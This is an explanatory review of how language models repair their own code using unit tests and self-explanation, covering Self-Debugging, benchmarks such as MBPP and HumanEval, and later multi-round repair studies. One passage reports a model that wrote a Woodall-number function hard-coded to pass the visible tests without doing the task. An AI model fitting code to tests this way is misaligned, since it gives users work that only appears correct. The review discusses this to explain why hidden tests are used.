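# Repairing AI-written code with unit tests and self-explanation: methods, evidence and limits

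## How a language model tests and repairs its own code

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write a computer program from a request in plain English, but the first version often has mistakes. Human programmers seldom get a program right the first time either, so they run the code, work out what went wrong and change it. A repair loop uses the same routine with a language model, which writes a program, receives feedback and revises the program. Each pass after the first attempt counts as one repair round. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) described the best-known version, Self-Debugging, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. Its feedback comes from running the program on tests, from the model's own explanation of what the code does, or from both.

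### What a test can settle

A unit test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result, usually against an expected output. The documentation for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing framework, similarly describes a test case as a check for a specific response to particular inputs.

Suppose someone asks a model to "return the second largest number in a list", and the model answers with `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second item from the end. On [4, 9, 7] it returns 7. On [5, 5, 3], which sorts to [3, 5, 5], it returns 5. The request doesn't say whether duplicates count separately. A teacher ranking exam marks might count two tied top marks separately and want 5, while someone who wants distinct values needs 3.

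Suppose a program is meant to return the second-largest number in a list, and it returns 5 for [5, 5, 3]. Whoever writes a test on that list must choose an expected output. Software engineers call whatever decides if an output is right a test oracle, and here the oracle is the single digit the test writer types. If that digit is 3, the program fails. The failure reveals a real bug if the requester wants distinct values, but it is a false alarm if the requester counts duplicates. The opposite error is a missed bug, where a wrong program passes every test. A lone test on [4, 9, 7] would miss the bug for the requester who wants distinct values, because both readings of the request give 7 on that list.

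*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) includes 974 small Python tasks written by crowdworkers. One task is to write a function "to count the most common words in a dictionary", but only the tests make clear that the function should return the top four, in descending order of frequency. The model was given those tests and still missed the requirement.

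Experiments on repair usually split the tests into visible ones, whose results the model may use while it works, and hidden ones, which are used only to grade the final program. The split guards against code that passes the tests without doing the task, which Austin and colleagues occasionally saw. They asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on) and showed the model three tests, only one of which used a real Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a function that returned true for 383 and false for everything else. When Chen and colleagues tried Self-Debugging on the same collection of tasks, they showed the model one test per task and hid the other two.

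### Pass rates and benchmarks

A pass rate is the share of problems for which the program passes all the grading tests. It can be much lower than the share of individual tests passed. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), the model GPT-Neo passed about 15% of the individual tests on introductory problems but fully solved only about 4% of the problems.

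Researchers often let a model try several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing a larger number n of programs for each problem, counting the c programs that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random all fail. With 10 programs of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

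Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it wrote one program for each, and 70.2% when it wrote 100 and at least one had to pass. The gain did not come from feedback, because Codex wrote each program from the problem statement without seeing earlier failures. The tests did matter for identifying a correct program. A further-trained version of Codex wrote at least one passing program in 100 for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose one program without running the tests, taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

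Five benchmarks recur in research on repair:

- HumanEval, the source of those Codex scores, gives the opening line and description of a Python function and asks for the rest. It has 164 hand-written problems, with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is the crowdworkers' collection, and asks for short Python functions that a beginner could write, each with a description of about a sentence and three tests.
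- APPS asks for solutions to 10,000 problems from coding websites, which run from beginners' exercises to competition level.
- LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, built from programming contests, asks for solutions to problems with known release dates, so that researchers can restrict a trial to problems newer than the model's training data.
- SWE-bench, from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, asks for a change to a whole codebase that resolves a real bug report or feature request from the code-sharing site GitHub. The grading tests include at least one that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and others that check whether older features still work.

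None of these test sets catches every error. Austin and colleagues wrote deliberately awkward extra tests for 50 MBPP problems. Their model had solved 33 of the 50 by the original tests but only 29 by both sets, so about 12% of its apparent solutions were wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that almost every pass rate on HumanEval fell under an enlarged set of tests, by up to 28.9% with 100 attempts allowed. SWE-bench also had the opposite problem, with tests that could reject correct solutions. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), some of its tests were too specific and some of its issue descriptions too vague. An overly specific test on a vague request causes the same problem as in the [5, 5, 3] example, but in a codebase of several hundred thousand lines. The paper also reports that OpenAI worked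 with the benchmark's creators on a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified.

### One trip round the loop

Here is the loop at work on the second-largest request, with one visible test: input [5, 5, 3], expected output 3.

1. Generate. The model reads the request and writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`.
2. Run. The surrounding software executes the program on [5, 5, 3] and records the output, 5, or an error message if the program crashes. It may also record values along the way, such as the sorted list [3, 5, 5]. All of this is execution feedback.
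3. Explain. The model puts into words what its code does: it sorts the list and takes the second item from the end, so a repeated maximum fills both top places. This is explanation feedback. Self-Debugging has a variant in which the model narrates the execution line by line, but the narration is the model's own prediction of what happens and no record of an actual run, so it can be wrong.
4. Judge. Something has to decide whether the program is acceptable. With a test, a comparison of 5 with 3 does it. Without one, the model compares its explanation with the request and gives a verdict.
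5. Revise. The model receives the request, the failed program and the feedback, and writes `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, where `set` drops repeated values. On [5, 5, 3] the new program returns 3.
6. Stop. The loop ends when the judge accepts the program or when the rounds run out.

The loop has fixed a bug for the requester who wants distinct values, but it has broken a correct program for the requester who counts duplicates. Inside the loop the two cases are identical, with the same failed test, an accurate explanation and a revised program that passes. The revision also crashes on [5, 5], because removing duplicates leaves only one number, and the visible test does not reveal this.

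Actual systems merge or skip steps. Self-Debugging has three (generation, explanation and feedback), and its simplest form omits the explanation. *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (Liventsev, Grishina and colleagues, 2023) uses five: synthesize, execute, instruct, debug and rank. The "instruct" step turns a failed test into a written instruction for the model, and "rank" keeps the best of several candidate programs. The judging step can also continue after a test passes. When one MBPP test is visible and two are hidden, a program that passes the visible test may still be wrong, and Self-Debugging lets the model decide whether to keep debugging.

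### Where the feedback comes from

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) splits correction into three roles: a model that produces an output, a critic that comments on it and a refiner that acts on the comment. A single language model can fill all three roles, but the critic can also be something else, and for code there are several options.

Supplied tests come from the requester or the benchmark and can carry information that the request lacks, such as the 3 in the example. With self-written tests, the model that wrote the program also chooses the expected output. A model that took the request to include duplicates would write 5, and its program would pass. A compiler or interpreter, the software that translates or runs the code, needs no expected output, but it only catches programs that fail to run. It would not flag `sorted(xs)[-2]` on [5,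 5, 3], because that code runs without error. The model's own judgement needs no tools but adds no new facts.

When a problem description is ambiguous, a person can tell the model which reading they meant. Austin and colleagues tested this kind of help on 50 MBPP problems by having people give the model one-sentence hints. The model solved 30% of the problems unaided, 55% after one hint and over 65% after four. One hint also helped more than letting the model generate five programs instead of one. The people could read the tests and tell the model what it had overlooked, so the result is little evidence of how well a model can criticise itself.

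*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks such signals from strongest to weakest, with formal verifiers (programs that check a mathematical proof) at the top and a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. According to the survey, the improvements researchers have demonstrated follow the same order. It describes self-written tests as noisy and prone to share the errors of the code that the model wrote alongside them. The ranking is a sensible guide to how reliably a signal reflects what it checks, but not to whether the check matches what the requester wanted. If the expected output is wrong, changing the teacher's program to match it breaks the program, even when the comparison is faultless.

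### Before 2023

The explaining step resembles an older habit among programmers, commonly called "rubber duck debugging." A 1999 programming handbook by Andrew Hunt and David Thomas tells of a programmer who carried a rubber duck around and explained his code to it. Putting each step into words tends to expose the one that doesn't do what the programmer says it does. Chen and colleagues present Self-Debugging as a version of this habit. The comparison is slightly too generous, since a programmer usually knows what the program is for, while the model has only the request to go on.

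The revising step comes from automated program repair, which looks for a change that makes a faulty program behave as specified. By the late 2010s researchers were training neural networks to do this, mostly on faulty programs written by people. They then had one network write the program and a separately trained one repair it.

In *Synthesize, Execute and Debug*, Gupta, Christensen and colleagues (2020) built such a pair for Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Each task came with five visible input-output examples and one hidden one. The repairer went through the faulty program piece by piece, keeping, deleting, replacing or inserting code, and could use a trace of what the program did when run. The writing network made too few mistakes to provide enough training data, so the researchers first trained the repairer on correct programs that they had damaged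 at random. The search stopped when it found a program that passed all five visible examples or reached its edit limit. Starting from a single program by the writing network, repair cut the share of tasks failed from 39% to about 16%. Beam search, a standard method that keeps many likely candidates from the writing network, failed 22% with 32 candidates. Repair did better, but it had up to 100 edit steps, so the two methods did not get the same number of tries.

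In *Neural Program Synthesis with a Differentiable Fixer*, Balog, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared a "fixer" with beam search, giving both the same budget of program runs. The programs rearranged text, as spreadsheet formulas can. The fixer never saw the failed program, only its inputs, the outputs it had produced and the outputs it should have produced. After ten steps, the fixer had solved 61% of the tasks and beam search 53%. Because the fixer made the whole system larger, they also tested beam search with a network slightly bigger than that system, and it solved 56%. Seeing the wrong outputs seems to have helped, but the same four examples were used for both feedback and grading, with no hidden tests to catch a program that merely fitted them.

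Self-Debugging replaced the trained repair model with a general language model that writes the program, explains it and revises it. The model's prompt includes a few worked examples of debugging.

### Repair or another try

Self-repair results are harder to interpret because a model that revises its program also gets another attempt at the problem. The Codex scores show how much further attempts can help a model even without feedback. In LiveCodeBench's self-repair task, the model sees the error from its failed program and tries once more. The score counts the first program if it was correct and the repair otherwise. Any gain over the ordinary score therefore combines the effect of the error message with the effect of a second attempt.

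Liventsev and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between repairing and replacing. With a cap of 1,000 programs per problem, a system can use them all to revise one candidate, all for fresh attempts, or some for each. A fair comparison must let the fresh attempts use the same visible tests to pick a winner, because knowing which programs failed helps even a system that never reads the error messages. The 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues points to recent experiments that try to separate the effect of feedback from those of resampling, formatting corrections and extra computing time. These can all inflate a simple before-and-after comparison, so a higher pass rate after a round of repair does not by itself show that the feedback improved the code.

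## The 2023 Self-Debugging experiments

Earlier research had suggested that language models couldn't yet correct code without outside feedback, such as unit tests or a person's instructions. But models could already describe code fairly well, so Chen and colleagues had the model explain its program line by line, as in rubber duck debugging, rather than predict the error. The model then compared its explanation with the request.

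The experiments tested self-debugging on writing database queries, translating C++ into Python, and writing the short Python functions of MBPP. The models were Codex (code-davinci-002), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from OpenAI, and StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters. All four are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. In the main comparisons, each model wrote one program per problem, choosing the most likely next piece of text at each step, and then had up to ten rounds to repair it.

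### The prompts and the four kinds of feedback

A few-shot prompt starts with a few solved examples for the model to follow. Each debugging example contains an attempted program and feedback, followed by a corrected program if the attempt was wrong. The debugging prompts have nine examples for database queries, two for translation, and six for MBPP, or three when explanations take up the space. Some of the query and MBPP examples start from a correct program, which shows the model when to leave code alone. The researchers also wrote chat prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that contain instructions but no examples.

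One translation example in the paper shows all four kinds of feedback on the same bug. A C++ function counts the zeros at the end of n factorial by dividing n by 5, then 25, then 125, and adding up the results. C++ drops the remainder when dividing whole numbers, so 9 / 5 is 1. The Python translation uses the same division operator, but in Python 9 / 5 is 1.8.

- Simple feedback is a bare verdict. The model learns only that the translation doesn't do the same thing as the original.
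- Unit test feedback adds the failed test and the actual result. For the input 9 the function should return 1, and it returned 1.8.
- Explanation feedback has the model describe the C++ code and the translation line by line, alongside the test result. Here the two descriptions of the faulty line are practically identical, since both have the "quotient" going into the counter. Someone who read only the explanations would not find the bug.
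- Trace feedback has the model narrate the run on the failed input, step by step. The narration arrives at 1.8 and then blames the difference between division in the two languages.

The corrected translation uses `//`, Python's operator for whole-number division. The model writes the trace without running the code, so the trace adds no outside information beyond the failed test. Later experiments used values recorded from real runs.

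### Repairing a database query without tests

The database problems come from Spider, a benchmark of questions that a model must turn into queries in SQL, the standard database language. The model receives the layout of the tables and one row from each. One question is which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status. Customers and orders are in separate tables, and each order has a single status.

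The model first restates the question and works out how many columns the answer should have, which is one, for the names. The repair then goes as follows:

1. The first query looks for orders that are "On Road" or "Shipped". The model explains that this returns customers with either status, notices that the question wants both, and rejects the query.
2. The second query replaces "or" with "and". No single order can have both statuses, so the result is an empty table. The model's explanation identifies the two conditions as mutually exclusive, and it rejects this query too.
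3. The third query makes one list of customers with an "On Road" order and another of customers with a "Shipped" order, and keeps the names that appear on both. The model accepts it.

The researchers also put a shorter version of this sequence, starting from the second query, into the prompt as a worked example. It therefore shows the behaviour they wanted the model to imitate and is not evidence that a model can do it. Even the accepted query can give a wrong result, because it matches customers by name. If one customer called George has the first status and a different George has the second, the list includes George. The explanation describes the result as the names of customers with both statuses and does not mention this problem.

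One question in the experiment was about countries with English and French as official languages. The model's first query found countries where people speak both. The model explained the query accurately, and comparing that explanation with the question showed that the query didn't require the languages to be official. The revised query added that condition. The rubber duck routine worked as intended here because the first query did something sensible, and a plain description was enough to show that it was the wrong thing.

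Spider supplies no tests, but the few-shot version of the loop runs each query and includes up to two rows of the result in the prompt that asks for an explanation. The "and" query returns no rows, which strongly suggests that something is wrong. Explanation feedback on Spider is therefore partly execution feedback, although the model has no expected answer to compare the result with.

### What the models could see

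Because Spider has no unit tests, the model has to check its own queries. It can accept a wrong query, or reject a correct one and break it, so any gain is the number of queries fixed minus the number broken.

The translation problems come from TransCoder, a collection of matching functions in several programming languages. There are 560 problems with ten tests each, and the model may use all ten. The expected outputs are those of the C++ original, which largely settles what counts as correct. One test passes the letter K to a function meant for strings of digits and expects 6. A faithful translation has to return 6 because the original does, though this would be a strange requirement in most settings.

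The drawback is that the same ten tests determine the final score. Repair starts only if a translation fails one of them, so it can never lower the score. A translation that merely fits the ten tests also counts as a success. TransCoder therefore shows how well a model can use a complete set of correct tests, but not how its translations behave on other inputs.

MBPP is the harder and more realistic case, with one visible and two hidden tests for each of 500 problems. Once a program passes the visible test, the chat prompts let the model reconsider it once, and the system keeps the revision only if it also passes that test. The final program must then pass the two hidden tests, whose results the model never sees, so gains on MBPP are better evidence of real repair than the larger gains on TransCoder.

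### What the tests contributed

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the two benchmarks that have tests. In the "One fresh attempt" comparison, the model writes a second program from scratch whenever the first fails the full set of tests.

| Benchmark and model | First program | One fresh attempt | Bare verdict | Test results | Tests and explanation | Tests and imagined trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
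| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| MBPP, StarCoder | 47.2 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |

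In every row, programs revised after a bare verdict scored higher than the first programs, and those revised with test results scored higher still. With test results, GPT-4's score rose from 72.8% for the first program to 80.6% on MBPP, and from 77.3% to 88.8% on TransCoder. The paper gives no margins of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why all seven results follow the same pattern.

The bare verdict also depends on tests, because the system runs the program to find out whether it failed. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment without execution, so the model had to judge for itself whether its program was correct. Codex's accuracy on MBPP then fell from 61.4% to 57.6%, because it broke 19 more programs than it fixed, out of 500. When the system ran the one visible test and told Codex only whether the program had passed, without showing it any wrong output, accuracy reached 68.2%,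 more than ten points higher than without execution.

For GPT-4, the difference on MBPP was smaller, at 76.0% without execution and 78.8% with it. GPT-4 gained about three points from rereading its own code, which the other models mostly could not do when told only whether the code passed the tests. On TransCoder, rereading helped GPT-4 little, and learning only whether the code passed raised its score to just 80.9%. Seeing the failed test and the actual result added another eight points. In the other six rows, that step added between one point and slightly more than two.

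This kind of feedback may suit translation bugs well. When the code looks the same in both languages, "These two functions differ" doesn't help much in finding the bug, while a result of 1.8 instead of 1 shows that the problem is the division. The test with the letter K helped similarly. The original Python subtracted one character from another, which C++ allows and Python doesn't. Simple feedback failed to fix the function, but the error message from the failed test named the operation, and the model then converted the characters to numbers before subtracting. This doesn't explain why GPT-4 benefited so much more than Codex and GPT-3.5 did.

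The experiments support two uses for a correct test. The model can use the pass or fail result to decide whether to keep its code or revise it, and the test's details to help locate the fault. The researchers did not include wrong tests, which would lead the model to try to fix bugs that don't exist.

### What the explanations contributed

The case for explanations rests largely on Spider, and there mostly on Codex. The paper's abstract reports a consistent gain of 2–3% on that benchmark. For Codex this is fair. Explanation took it from 77.5% to 80.8% when it started from one query, and from 81.3% to 84.1% when the starting query was the pick of 32. A bare verdict did nothing in either case. But "consistently" refers to different numbers of starting queries from Codex. Starting from one query each, the other models barely moved:

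| Spider | First query | Bare verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.5 | 77.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| StarCoder | 64.7 | 64.9 | 64.9 |

GPT-3.5 gained about one percentage point with self-explanation, but it gained the same when told only whether its code was correct, so the explanation added nothing. GPT-4 and StarCoder gained less than half a point.

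Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did poorly on Spider because OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, and it was worse than Codex at picking up a pattern from examples. Their results from mixing the models fit this. When GPT-3.5 explained and repaired queries that Codex had written, the score rose from 81.3% to 83.0%, compared with 81.7% when the feedback was only a right-or-wrong verdict. The researchers used instructions without examples here, having found that examples made little difference to GPT-3.5's debugging. Explanation can therefore help a model other than Codex, though one model repairing another's work is not self-repair. Skill at writing code also seems only loosely related to skill at repairing it. Codex wrote clearly worse Python than GPT-3.5, yet it repaired GPT-3.5's MBPP programs about as well as GPT-3.5 did, scoring 73.6% against 74.2% with the fullest feedback.

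Explanations added little once a model had test results. On MBPP, GPT-4 went from 80.6% to 80.4%, or one problem fewer, while Codex gained two problems, StarCoder none and GPT-3.5 ten. On TransCoder, Codex gained about five problems, GPT-4 about nine and GPT-3.5 none. The average gain across these seven results was roughly two-thirds of a percentage point. Imagined execution traces had less consistent effects. They helped Codex a little on MBPP but lowered its TransCoder score by almost four points, leaving it below what it scored when told only whether its code was correct.

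The MBPP comparison may slightly understate the benefit of explanations, because they take up so much room that the few-shot prompt could hold only three worked examples instead of six. Part of the TransCoder gain, however, may not come from debugging. When the researchers had Codex explain the C++ function before translating it, with no repair afterwards, its score with one translation rose from 80.4% to 83.0%. Describing what a function does seems to help a model write the code in the first place. The explanation feedback on TransCoder includes a description of the C++ function, so the results don't show how much of the feedback's benefit came from noticing errors in the translation.

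Explanations and traces helped Codex more when it had no execution results. Its accuracy on MBPP fell to 57.6% when it judged its code without explaining or tracing it. Accuracy was 64.4% with an explanation and 66.2% with an imagined trace, the latter nearly five points above its starting accuracy. The MBPP problem statement includes the visible test, so a model can trace its program without running it and compare the imagined output with the expected one, which is a weaker check than running the code but much better than judging it without any such support.

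GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained much less from explanations or traces. Without execution, GPT-3.5's TransCoder score stayed at 89.1% under all three kinds of feedback, and its MBPP score rose by at most 1.6 points. GPT-4's MBPP score rose to 76.0% with or without an explanation, and a trace added 0.4 points. An explanation can't lead to a fix if the model still judges its program correct, and the researchers describe both models as overconfident in their first programs when they could not run them, though GPT-4 was less so on Python.

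In one of the worked examples for MBPP, the task is to count the ways of covering a board 3 squares high and n wide with dominoes. A faulty program returns 1 for a board one square wide, when the right answer is 0, since dominoes can't cover three squares. The line-by-line explanation in the prompt correctly says that the board cannot be filled, but then justifies the program's answer by saying there is "only one way to fill it: by not placing any dominoes." The program passes the visible test, which uses a board two squares wide, but the feedback in the example still calls the code wrong without giving a reason, and a quite different program follows. A model that imitates this example learns not to treat a passing test as proof that the code is correct, which is useful on MBPP, but the example doesn't show how an explanation could expose the fault.

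These results suggest that explanations can partly replace tests but add little when tests are available. They worked well as a replacement only for Codex on Spider and MBPP, where it had some help from the query results and the visible test, respectively. The researchers also tried having the model write messages about errors in the code's logic, but in preliminary trials these brought no benefit beyond the line-by-line explanation.

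### Repair compared with more samples

The paper also claims that Self-Debugging can match or beat methods that generate more than ten times as many programs. To choose among several programs, the system runs them all, discards any that crash or fail a visible test, and picks one with the most common result.

The claim holds for Codex on Spider, where repairing a single query gave 80.8%, about the same as the 80.7% from choosing among 16 unrepaired queries. Choosing among 8 queries and then repairing the chosen one gave 82.5%, better than choosing among 32 without repair. On TransCoder, repairing one translation did better than using 5 samples and came close to using 10. The claim fails on MBPP, where repairing a single Codex program gave 69.8%, or 70.8% with an imagined execution trace, while choosing among 10 programs gave 72.2%. Repairing the chosen program raised that to 75.6%, so repair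 worked better on MBPP as an addition to sampling than as a replacement for it.

Self-Debugging with test results beat one fresh attempt in six of the seven rows of the first table. The exception was GPT-3.5 on MBPP, where a fresh attempt scored 72.6% and Self-Debugging with test results scored 72.2%. Fresh attempts had an advantage on MBPP because the system checked the first program against all three tests before deciding whether to try again, but they got only one more try, while the repair loop had up to ten.

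Counting programs also understates how much computation repair takes. In the few-shot setting, each repaired query requires a prompt with nine worked examples, and the model must write an explanation and a verdict as well as the new SQL. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, included such extra computation when they compared repair with fresh attempts.

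### Which errors the loop fixed, and how quickly

Most of the repaired programs were already nearly right. On Spider, Codex improved most on the questions that needed the most complex queries. Its accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.9% on the hardest questions and from 84.5% to 85.2% on medium ones. Its first queries tended to have the right structure but miss a detail. About 26% of the fixes corrected the conditions that select rows, 17% added a missing instruction to drop duplicates, 14% corrected how the query joined tables, and 11% changed the number of columns. These percentages are consistent with a total of 35 repaired queries, so the smaller categories probably hold two or three cases each.

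Several of the worked examples in the prompt demonstrate the same mistakes, including a missing instruction to drop duplicates, a surplus column and a wrong condition, so Codex may have been partly checking for mistakes it had just been shown. The examples can't have been enough by themselves, though, because the bare-verdict prompt contains the same nine examples without the explanations, and it left Codex's results unchanged.

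With tests available, most of the fixes were to programs that ran normally but returned the wrong answer. These made up 62% of GPT-3.5's fixes on TransCoder and 69% of GPT-4's on MBPP. The rest were crashes, which an interpreter alone could have caught. More than 30% of the TransCoder fixes addressed differences between the two languages, like the division bug. On MBPP, the model could repair over 10% of the programs by reordering a function's arguments or matching their types. Those faults are in how the test calls the function, so the function's logic may already have been correct.

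Chen and colleagues note that when the first program is far from correct, the model tends to write a new one and make little use of the old code or its explanation. Debugging is then close to a fresh attempt with a failed program in the prompt. For example, one MBPP task asks for run-length encoding, which turns a list into counts of consecutive repeats. The first program counts how often each number appears in the whole list. The program after debugging walks through the list counting each run, and shares almost nothing with the first.

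The experiments allowed up to ten rounds of debugging, but most successful repairs finished within three. On Spider, one round was typically enough, and later rounds changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. On TransCoder, Codex with tests and explanations gained around 12 points in the first round, almost all of its total improvement.

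## Before-and-after studies over repeated rounds

Since 2025, researchers have run the repair loop on newer models and counted how many problems each had solved after every round. The results resemble those from Self-Debugging, with a large gain in the first round and little after the third. They clearly show that a model solves more problems with several tries than with one, but it is harder to tell how much the feedback contributes.

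### Seven models, five attempts

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on HumanEval and on a cleaned-up set of 257 MBPP problems. Each model first received a function's opening line and description. Software extracted the code from its reply and ran the tests on it. If a test failed, the model received the problem again with its latest program and Python's error message, and wrote a new version. The loop stopped at the first program that passed every test, or after the fifth attempt.

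The table gives the percentage of problems solved so far.

| Model | HumanEval, first program | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP, first program | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
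| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Total gains ranged from 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and from 16 to 30 points on MBPP, and 76–95% of the gains came in the first two rounds. On HumanEval, no model solved more than one extra problem in the fourth repair. Arimbur concludes that even small models can now repair their code without special training, since Llama 3.1 8B also improved.

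Small differences between models are weak evidence here that one is better, because the same model's score varies between runs. Arimbur later reran four of the models to compare repair prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B's first score on HumanEval was 81.1%, 82.9% and 84.1% in three runs with the same opening prompt.

### Gains that start from a low first score

The MBPP gains look too large. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 87% of HumanEval on its first attempt but only 64% of MBPP, whose problems are meant for beginners. After seeing one error message, it solved 87% of MBPP too.

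A likely reason is that many MBPP descriptions leave out details found only in the tests, as Austin and colleagues found, whereas HumanEval descriptions often include examples with their expected outputs. Arimbur's opening prompt contained no tests, but when a Python test fails, the standard error report prints the line that failed, which in MBPP usually contains both the input and the expected output. For the task about the most common words in a dictionary, the report would show a list of four words in descending order of frequency. The model would then be receiving part of the specification for the first time, which isn't quite the same as correcting a mistake.

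Arimbur's alternative explanation is that lower initial scores leave more room for improvement and that shorter problems are easier to diagnose. The first point is true, but it doesn't explain why the initial scores were so low.

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) compared repair with and without the tests in the opening prompt. They ran OpenCodeInterpreter, a tool that writes and repairs code, on the MBPP benchmark with three low-cost models. The first repair increased the number of solved problems by an average of 4.6% when the prompt included the tests and 871% when it didn't. The second repair added another 0.7% with the tests and 11% without them. The two versions behaved almost identically only in later rounds.

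An average increase of 871% is possible only if at least one model started at about 10% or lower. The prompts without tests therefore probably lacked something very basic, such as the name of the function that the tests call. Arimbur did supply the function's opening line, so the effect of missing details must be much smaller in that study. Missing details probably still account for a good part of the gap between the MBPP and HumanEval gains. The exact share is unknown because Arimbur did not repeat the MBPP trial with tests in the first prompt.

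Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 17.1 points on HumanEval, the largest of the seven, also reflects a problem with extracting its code. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Arimbur reports that this text sometimes interfered with the extraction. Its first score was therefore 13 points below that of Flash, the lighter model.

Faulty code extraction can inflate the apparent benefit of repair. Qwen3 32B is an example, because its reasoning can be switched off for comparison. With reasoning off, the model first scored 87.8%, and repair added 4.9 points, bringing it to 92.7%. With reasoning on, stray reasoning text caused syntax errors, which lowered the first score to 75.0%. Repair then added 14.0 points, nearly three times as much, but the final score was only 89.0%.

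### A score that cannot fall

Arimbur's experiment, like Self-Debugging's translation trials, uses the same tests to grade a program and to decide when to stop the loop. The cumulative score therefore can't fall, even if the feedback is poor.

If a model has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt and retries after each failure without feedback, its expected score rises from 30% to 51%, 66%, 76% and 83% over five attempts. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the first two retries. The final score is 83% because the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

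The curve flattens sooner when some problems are harder than others. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success on half the problems and no chance on the rest, the solve rate again starts at 30%, but then rises to 42%, 46.8%, 48.7% and 49.5% over four retries. The first two retries now account for 86% of the gain, which is well within Arimbur's range. Repeated guessing produces a steep rise followed by a plateau, so this pattern can't show that the feedback worked.

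The model in Arimbur's retries always chose the most likely next piece of text, so it would have written nearly the same program if given the same prompt. The retries were therefore not independent guesses, and the failed program and error message did change what the model wrote. But almost any change to the prompt can lead to a different program, even if the change carries no information about the bug.

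*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found the same flattening in practice. Small code models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had up to eight tries. Between 46% and 53% of the attainable gain came within two iterations, even when the models retried without seeing their failed program.

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides another comparison, although its models repaired faulty code that the researchers supplied. On 178 single-function bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had fixed 68.2% after one round with test results and 75.7% after three. When told only that the code was wrong, it had fixed 59.4% after one round and 65.7% after three. Test results therefore raised the first-round repair rate by 8.8 percentage points. Rounds two and three added 7.5 points with test results and 6.3 without them, so most of the later improvement seems to require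 only further attempts.

### Does debugging ability decay?

Later repairs bring smaller gains in many settings. Kiecker and colleagues tested five tools on writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages, with up to ten repairs each. The first three or four repairs gave most of the benefit. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents, which plan and carry out their own steps, on 50 projects with incomplete instructions. Every model fixed a larger share of its remaining failures in the second round than in the third.

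Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the pattern with a formula for exponential decay:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of a given attempt, which their results suggest is roughly the share of still-unsolved problems that it solves. E₀ is the share of problems that the first program solves, t is the number of repairs, and a larger λ means a faster decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, which is about half an attempt for one version of GPT-3.5 and one and a half attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder. They tested 18 models on HumanEval and report that most lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. The curve fitted 13 models very well and three poorly. It could not be fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that model had solved every problem after about two attempts.

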